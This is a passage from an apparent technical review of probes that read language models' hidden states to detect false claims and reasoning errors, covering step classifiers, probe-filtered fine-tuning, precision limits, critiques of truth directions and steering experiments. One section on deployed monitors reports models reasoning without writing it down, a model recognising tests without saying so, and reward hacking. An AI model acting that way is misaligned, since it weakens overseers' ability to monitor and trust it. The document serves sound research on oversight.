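| A further 40 km by bus makes 200 km | Sound | Error |
| Wait, 60 × 2.5 is 150, so the total is 190 km | Sound | Sound |

The addition in the third step is correct, but it starts from a wrong number. A classifier that scored each step alone would have no basis for flagging it.

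The dataset has about 8,200 usable chains and 202,265 steps from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Claude 4.5 assigned the labels after being told whether the final answer was right, and people checked a sample. To represent a step, Lu and colleagues average the hidden states of its tokens, with weights that rise exponentially so that the last token counts 2.7 times as much as the first. The table gives AUROC for step labels and for the prefix label at the end of the chain, which indicates whether the whole chain went wrong. The comparison method averages the hidden states of all tokens so far.

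| Model | Step, average of all tokens | Step, weighted | End of chain, average of all tokens | End of chain, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.823 | 0.878 | 0.611 | 0.727 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.810 | 0.867 | 0.787 | 0.811 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.904 | 0.933 | 0.913 | 0.922 |

SAPLMA had step AUROCs of 0.828, 0.820 and 0.909, so restricting the average to the current step helps more than the choice of classifier. For Llama, 78.0% of the final verdicts were correct, but 73.5% of the model's final answers were wrong, so a classifier that rejected every chain would be nearly as accurate if the test set has the same proportion of wrong answers. The DeepSeek results are much stronger evidence that the classifier can tell right answers from wrong ones, because 87.5% of the verdicts were correct and only 48.3% of the answers were wrong.

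Performance also changed along the chain. In the first third of the steps, Llama's step classifiers had an AUROC of about 0.89 but found only 31% to 34% of errors at the standard threshold of 0.5. In the last third, their AUROC fell to about 0.82, but they found more than 80% of errors. Their scores evidently rise as a chain gets longer, so they catch more errors but also flag more sound steps. A classifier that used only a step's position might reproduce part of this pattern, since errors are more common in later steps. The main comparisons don't test that possibility because they include only methods based on internal representations.

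In four example chains, the prefix score rose quickly after an error and fell slowly after a correction. Lu and colleagues interpret this as a property of how errors accumulate in the model. Their training objective may produce it instead. With s as the step score and p as the prefix score, it includes the penalty

Σₜ max(0, sₜ − pₜ)² · sₜ²

This term pushes the prefix score up when the step score is higher than it. If the step score is 0.9 and the prefix score is 0.3, the penalty is 0.36 × 0.81 = 0.29. If the scores are swapped, the penalty is zero. The prefix labels still train the classifier to lower the prefix score after a correction, but this term does not reinforce that.

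### Probes as filters for training data

A probe can also improve factuality by selecting fine-tuning data, so that it doesn't have to run when a user asks a question. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) used probes this way with Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-2-7B. The researchers asked the models for biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms, and split the answers into single claims. They removed the claims that a filter rejected, merged the rest into new training texts and fine-tuned each model on them. If no claims were left, they used a refusal as the training text.

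One filter kept claims that a Wikipedia text supported, according to the automatic checker MiniCheck. The other used a logistic regression probe on the last token at a middle layer, trained on MiniCheck's labels for 151 to 250 other people, works or terms. A random filter was the control, and every method kept the same number of claims per text. The table shows the share of claims in new answers that MiniCheck labelled as supported, averaged over the three models.

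| Fine-tuning data | Biographies | Plots | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 29.9% | 37.1% |
| Random claims from the model's answers | 46.3% | 45.7% | 43.4% |
| Claims that Wikipedia supports | 62.6% | 59.2% | 57.8% |
| Claims that the probe accepts | 68.2% | 60.8% | 64.9% |

The probe did better than the document filter in all nine combinations of model and subject, even though the evaluation used the same checker as the filter and so should have favoured the filter. The probe's advantage was only 0.1 points for Llama on plots.

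By MiniCheck's standard, the probe's training texts were less factual than those from the document filter, so this improvement doesn't mean that the probe was better at recognising true claims. Claims accepted only by the probe were usually shorter and less detailed, so the fine-tuned models may have learned to make safer claims. Familiarity probably matters too, because the improvement over the document filter was generally largest for rarely mentioned subjects, where training on true but unfamiliar facts might encourage a model to guess.

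Fine-tuning also made the answers much shorter. Mistral's biographies went from 63 claims to between 10 and 11, and refusals rose from 1% to 29%. Supported claims per request fell from about 18 to 6, and unsupported claims fell from about 44 to 2. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much the user needs the missing details.

The gains partly transferred to other subjects. After training on one subject with the probe's filter, Mistral and Llama were more factual on another in 11 of 12 tests. The probe's filter also did better than the document filter in 11 of 12 tests, mostly by small margins.

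### Most alarms can be false

AUROC and recall don't tell a user how often an alarm is right. That depends on how common errors are. If a share π of claims is false, the detector finds a share r of them, and it wrongly flags a share f of the true claims, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

If 5% of 1,000 claims are false, a detector with 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate flags 45 of the 50 false claims and 95 of the 950 true ones. Only 45 of its 140 alarms, or 32%, are right. The table shows the same calculation for other error rates and for the 72% recall that Obeso and colleagues measured with adapters on Llama-3.3-70B.

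| False claims | Precision at 90% recall | Precision at 72% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 7% |
| 5% | 32% | 28% |
| 20% | 69% | 64% |
| 50% | 90% | 88% |

Precision depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on recall, and raising recall from 72% to 90% makes little difference to it. With 5% of claims false and 90% recall, half of the alarms are correct if the false-alarm rate falls to 4.7%, and nine out of ten are correct if it falls to 0.5%. The same detector also becomes less precise as language models improve, because they make fewer errors. Prompts designed to elicit many specific details, like those in LongFact, are likely to make precision look better than it would be in everyday use.

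The chance of at least one false alarm grows with the length of the answer. If false alarms are independent, an answer with 20 true claims has an 88% chance of at least one at a rate of 10% per claim, and an 18% chance at 1%. At the 10% rate, a system that withholds an answer after any alarm would therefore reject most answers of this length, even if every claim in them is true.

A detector with 32% precision can still save a reviewer time. In the example, a reviewer who checks the 140 flagged claims finds 45 of the 50 errors, while one who checks 140 claims at random finds about 7. The detector is useful for deciding what to check first but not for deleting claims automatically.

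### Monitors in deployed systems

Obeso and colleagues consider their detectors too unreliable for production. Companies are working on monitors that use internal activations, but their published work is mostly about behaviour rather than factual accuracy.

Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic describes, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, a growing concern that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems, because more capable models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The team found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations. Their stated aim is to detect misalignment that a model doesn't put into words, which is a different task from detecting a false date or citation.

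*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which one language model turns an activation into a written description and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output. The descriptions can suggest what a model is representing, but they do not score whether a claim is true.

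Researchers are also developing small classifiers to detect properties other than truth. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model exploits the way its work is graded instead of doing the task, and describes them as efficient enough for real-time use at scale. The UK government's AI Security Institute notes in its *Technical primer* (2 December 2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers have a poor understanding of how well they work and where they fail.

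## Theory and interventions: what the signal is and whether the model uses it

A probe can separate true statements from false ones by detecting a property that merely correlates with truth in its test data. Even if the probe does detect truth, the model may not use that information when choosing what to write. Philosophers and computer scientists have raised both problems since 2023.

### Properties that coincide with truth

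Levinstein and Herrmann, who showed that early probes failed on negated sentences, argue that better datasets cannot fully solve the problem. A probe would be most valuable for judging claims whose truth people don't already know. But supervised training needs reliable labels, so it has to leave out claims like "France is hexagonal" or "We are morally responsible for our choices". For the settled claims that remain, many other properties produce the same labels as truth. A probe might detect whether a sentence is true and easy to verify online, whether most Westerners believe it, or whether the scientific community accepts it. Negated sentences can rule out one alternative, that the probe detects whether a sentence is both true and free of negation. Ruling out every alternative would require sentences that nobody can label with confidence.

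Imperfect labels add to the problem. Azaria and Mitchell's dataset includes the claim that humans have five senses, a textbook simplification. If the claim is labeled "true", a probe that detects what textbooks contain will score better on it than one that detects truth.

In 2026, von Klinski and colleagues found signs of such a confound in probes meant to detect lies. They collected 8,916 human-reviewed answers from three models playing characters who reject established facts. Many of the eight published probes they tested failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same persona prompt, so that a probe could not score well just by recognising the persona.

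Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that an accurate probe may not reveal what the model itself represents as true. They compare the probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts rely entirely on the uncle's information, but he doesn't believe them or use them to buy shares. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore adopt three conditions that Harding proposed for a pattern of activations to represent a property. Probe accuracy tests only the first, that the pattern carries information about the property. The other two are that the model uses the pattern and that the pattern can misrepresent the property.

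### Why consistency cannot single out truth

Contrast-consistent search needs no truth labels for training, so it could in principle learn from disputed claims. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that its loss does not favour truth over other features. Take any yes–no feature of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, and let h be 1 if the question has the feature and 0 if not. A probe that gives p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a loss of

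[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

This is the lowest possible loss, and the probe's final answer to each question is simply h.

They also proved that any probe can be modified to give any desired set of answers without changing the loss. Replacing both scores with 1 minus their value reverses an answer, so 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. This second proof uses a corrected loss that treats high and low scores symmetrically.

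The theorems show that such probes exist, but the probes may not be linear, or training may not find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what training finds, using film reviews and the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. They added the word "Banana" to half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The probes' accuracy at telling whether a review was positive fell to 50%, and many of the 50 training runs produced probes that separated the two words perfectly. When they instead inserted a random opinion from a character called Alice, the probes predicted Alice's opinion.

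A probe that detected only the word "Banana" would give both texts in a pair the same score, which the loss penalises, so the successful runs must have combined the inserted word with the answer at the end of the text. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a similar ambiguity for Alice, because the probe may only detect whether Alice's word matches the final one. A third experiment avoids this ambiguity with a prompt that showed Alice sorting texts by topic and always giving wrong answers about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the runs gave the wrong answers Alice would give, while accuracy on other topics stayed high.

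Burns argued in 2022 that only a few features would behave like truth, so researchers could list them and identify the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict internet text. Their experiments show that some competing features exist, but not how many. Marks and Tegmark respond to the wider critique by testing specific alternatives, such as text probability, but they do not test common belief.

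Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out what would count as better evidence. They propose four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it gives compatible verdicts on negations, combinations and paraphrases.
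- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading it works across subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it when producing output.

They argue that no single criterion is enough. Common belief, for example, could satisfy accuracy and much of coherence.

They also reject the argument that a system trained only to predict words cannot track truth. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track truth in some areas because it helps them reproduce. A mathematical model can address whether tracking truth also helps to predict text.

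### How next-word prediction could create a truth direction

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) starts from the hypothesis that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If a page includes the claim that the Moon landing was a hoax, a model can predict the next claim better by assigning more probability to false ones.

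In their artificial data, each sequence has the form x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects and y and y′ are attributes. Every subject has one correct attribute, g(x). With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that ignores the first pair can predict only that y′ is correct with a probability of about ρ. If it can tell whether the first pair is true, its average loss on y′ falls, when there are many possible attributes, by

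H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This saves a full bit when half the sequences are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

Ravfogel and colleagues then show how a model with a single attention layer can detect whether the pair is true. The layer combines a contribution from each token. Take the pair "capital of France" and "Paris", and simplify by setting all strengths to 1. The subject's contribution subtracts a vector for France and adds one for the remembered answer, Paris. The attribute's contribution adds a vector for the subject it belongs to, France, and subtracts one for itself, Paris.

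| Sequence | Sum of the two contributions | Length |
|---|---|---|
| capital of France, Paris | −France + France + Paris − Paris | 0 |
| capital of France, Rome | −France + Italy + Paris − Rome | 2 |

In the false case, the remainder has length 2 because it is the sum of four perpendicular vectors of length 1. A linear probe cannot use this difference in length yet, because false sequences leave remainders in many directions around the true ones. The next step, layer normalisation, rescales each hidden state to a fixed length. Suppose the rest of the hidden state is the same for every sequence and has length 3. After rescaling to length 1, that shared part has length 1 in a true sequence and 3/√(3² + 2²) = 0.83 in a false one. A threshold of 0.9 along the shared direction then separates true sequences from false ones. After a true first pair, rescaling also makes the model more confident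 in the remembered answer for the second subject.

Small trained models developed this signal in two stages. With 512 subjects, 512 attributes and 99% true sequences, a one-layer model memorised the facts within 1,000 training batches. It began to separate true from false sequences only after about 7,500 batches, and only in its normalised representations. Transformers trained on simple English sentences developed similarly. Ravfogel and colleagues trained each one on a single relation, such as where people work, so the experiment does not show that one direction would cover several kinds of fact.

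Evidence that real text has the required pattern is also limited. In 2,913 news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both labeled "certain-false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But in such labels, "false" normally means that the text presents an event as something that did not happen. "The dam did not burst" can be a true report, so the figure may not measure how false claims cluster.

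A test on Llama-3-8B fits the hypothesis better. After two true sentences about the languages people speak, the correct answer in the next sentence was about 4.5 times as likely as after two false ones. The model may simply have been continuing a pattern of wrong answers, but the hypothesis predicts this behaviour too.

"Truth" in the artificial data means the attribute that appears most often with a subject. If a misconception were more common in the training text than the fact, the model would learn the misconception by the same mechanism. The theory explains how a linear signal could arise, but the signal it predicts is close to the one Levinstein and Herrmann warn about.

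### Recall of knowledge instead of truth

A strong association can also produce a wrong answer. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) give an example in which a model's association between Barack Obama and Chicago helps it complete a sentence about where he studied, but can also lead it to write that he was born there. They argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, so this error should produce hidden states much like those of a correct answer.

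They asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to complete 12,293 factual sentences built from Wikidata. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the subject's tokens and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They classed an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The table shows the AUROC of different signals for separating each kind of error from correct answers.

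| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Hidden states of the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Part of this difference follows from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They counted an error as associated only if it depended on the subject more than the average correct answer did, so a probe cannot use weak dependence to detect these errors. But associated errors also resembled correct answers in ways that the sorting did not require. For example, the subject's hidden states had nearly the same length in both, but were up to about 5% shorter in unassociated errors.

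Hidden states may still contain something beyond recall. For associated errors in Llama, the last-token probe reached 0.69, while answer probability and popularity were at chance. The probe also used the final layer, which is rarely the best one.

Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's errors overall, but about 29% of its errors on the most popular subjects, where 52% of answers were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. An average over all errors therefore understates how much associated errors matter for a probe used on well-known subjects.

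Cheang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama to refuse the kind of question that had produced unassociated errors. It then refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of those with associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. The training evidently did not teach it to distinguish associated errors from correct answers.

This account is compatible with the mechanism described by Ravfogel and colleagues, in which a model compares a stated attribute with the one it has stored. That comparison can reveal a false statement written by someone else. But when a model writes its own most likely answer, the stated and stored attributes usually match, even if both are wrong. This may be one reason probes do better on prepared statements than on a model's own answers.

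### A sentence about the probe itself

In a July 2026 blog post, Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, argues that no probe can capture truth exactly. The argument adapts Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language cannot contain its own complete definition of truth. For a probe that labels every sentence TRUE or FALSE, consider the sentence:

"The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE."

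1. If the probe outputs FALSE, the sentence describes the output correctly. The sentence is true, so the probe is wrong.
2. If the probe outputs TRUE, the sentence describes the output incorrectly. The sentence is false, so the probe is wrong again.
3. The probe has no other output, so it must misclassify this sentence.

The problem remains even if scores can fall between 0 and 1. "This sentence is not true" could consistently score 0.5, the solution of x = 1 − x. But "This sentence has a truth score below 0.5" has no consistent score. Any score below 0.5 makes it true, so it should score 1, and any other score makes it false, so it should score 0.

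The argument is sound, but it applies to any classifier that must label every sentence true or false, whether or not it uses directions or hidden states. A human judge faces the same problem with "This judge will call this sentence false". Once a probe has produced its output, the sentence about that probe is either true or false, and a person or a second classifier can label it correctly.

The argument sets no limit on accuracy for ordinary factual claims such as "The city of Riga is in Latvia", because their truth does not depend on a probe. If one sentence in a million were about the probe's own verdict, unavoidable errors would lower accuracy by at most one in a million. A probe that may decline to answer can avoid those errors, but it then leaves some true sentences unlabelled.

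Jansma also trained a small probe on Qwen3.5-4B with 120 sentences. It classified 94% of 36 ordinary test sentences correctly. Its only errors were on arithmetic, such as "five times seven is thirty-five", which is a familiar weakness of probes and unrelated to self-reference. Its scores for the self-referring sentences varied widely.

### Adding and removing a direction

To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers change the hidden states along it and observe the output. With h as a hidden state and v as a direction of length 1, the two basic interventions are

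adding: h′ = h + αv

removing: h′ = h − (h·v)v

Adding the direction v shifts the state along v by an amount α. If the output then changes as expected, later layers respond to something along v. Removing v sets the state's component along v to zero. If the output stays the same, the model did not need that component, although it may hold the same information in other directions.

An intervention's expected effect on the output is harder to specify for truth than for grammar. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that changing the representation of "people" from plural to singular should make "is" more likely than "are". But accurate beliefs would help both an honest model and a deceptive one, so changing a belief need not make the output more or less truthful. The clearest test is to ask the model whether a statement is true.

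Marks and Tegmark did this in 2023. They gave Llama-2 models two labelled statements about Spanish words and a third to label TRUE or FALSE. They then shifted the hidden states at the end of the third statement, by an amount that would turn the average false statement into the average true one according to the probe, or the reverse. With D as the probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE, averaged over statements, the effect of a push from false to true is

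effect = (D for shifted false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

If D is −0.6 for false statements, 0.6 for true ones and 0.36 for shifted false ones, the effect is 0.96/1.2 = 0.8. An effect of 0 means the shift leaves D unchanged, and 1 means it raises D for false statements to the value for true ones. The table shows results for Llama-2-13B.

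| Training data | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| City sentences | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| City sentences | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| City sentences and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| City sentences and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| City sentences and their negations | Contrast-consistent search | 0.31 | 0.73 |
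| Likely and unlikely non-factual text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

None of the directions were derived from sentences about Spanish words, so the large effects are good evidence that the model's verdict depends on something shared across subjects. They are weaker evidence that this shared feature is truth. The direction from non-factual text had an effect of 0.70, even though probes trained on that text did worse than chance on some truth datasets. True sentences about Spanish words are also much more probable than false ones, so shifting the model's representations towards "likely text" could produce the same verdict.

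Some of the advantage of difference of means over logistic regression may come from a longer push. The normalisation gives difference of means a push equal to the full gap between the class averages. For logistic regression, the length of the push is that gap multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so at 60 degrees it would be half as long. The methods differed less in the 70-billion-parameter model, where logistic regression trained on city sentences had effects of 0.55 and 0.99.

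### Steering a model's own answers

In 2023, Li and colleagues tried to make models write more truthful answers, a harder test than asking for a verdict. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, and chose the attention heads whose probes were most accurate. While the model wrote each token, they shifted the output of these heads by

α · σ · v

where v is the truth direction for a head and σ is the standard deviation of its activations along v. In the main setting, they shifted 48 heads by 15 standard deviations. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 judged the answers.

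| Model | Truthful before | Truthful after | Truthful × informative before | Truthful × informative after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% | 49.1% | 30.5% | 43.5% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% | 66.6% | 32.5% | 65.1% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% | 88.6% | 51.5% | 74.0% |

The last two columns give the truthful rate multiplied by the informative rate, because a model could be perfectly truthful by always replying "I have no comment". Dividing this combined score by the truthful rate shows that Vicuna's informative rate fell from about 93% to 84%, so some of its gain in truthfulness came with a loss of useful answers. LLaMA-7B did better with worked examples in the prompt than with steering, reaching a combined score of 49.5%.

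In a separate comparison on LLaMA-7B, the improvement depended on the choice of direction. The combined score rose from 30.5% to 42.3% with difference of means, to 34.8% with the probe's weights, to 33.4% with contrast-consistent search and to 31.2% with random directions. But when the method used 5% of the questions, LLaMA's accuracy at choosing between prepared answers barely changed, from 25.7% to 25.9%. Steering may therefore have made the written answers more cautious without much improving the model's ranking of facts. Some of the effect transferred to other datasets with the same directions, but it was much smaller than on TruthfulQA. Accuracy at choosing between answers rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU.

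More recent results are less favourable to general truth directions. Ying and colleagues (2026) found that a direction trained across domains slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers, while domain-specific directions slightly increased it. Ghosh found that removing truth directions did little to reverse the effect of a persona.

These findings do not directly contradict the earlier ones, because the experiments changed different things. Marks and Tegmark shifted the representation of a statement that the model had already read and was about to judge, whereas Ying and colleagues shifted the computation that produces an answer. A model could use a general direction to judge statements but retrieve facts in some other way. Ravfogel and colleagues made correct answers more likely in Llama-3-8B, even after misleading sentences, but their direction came from the same relation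 they tested. Their result fits the finding that narrower directions steer better.

### Decodable, used and useful

Information is decodable if a probe can recover it from hidden states. The model uses it if changing the representation changes the output in the expected way. It is useful for detection if the probe finds errors in new text more accurately than simpler methods. A result on one of these properties does not settle whether the other two hold.

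| Case | Decodable? | Used by the model? | Useful for detection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on city sentences, Llama-2-13B | Yes, including for Spanish words | Weak effect, 0.13 to 0.19 | Shown only for simple statements |
| Mean difference from likely and unlikely text, Llama-2-13B | Truth only where it matches probability | Strong effect, 0.54 to 0.70 | No, worse than chance on some datasets |
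| Phi-3.5-mini probe on the logic problems given to Qwen3-0.6B | Yes, AUROC 0.990 | Not by Qwen, which has no access to Phi's states | Yes, on those problems |

The Phi probe can therefore filter out Qwen's wrong answers, but a claim that Qwen is lying would require evidence from Qwen's own internal states, including evidence that those states influence what it writes.
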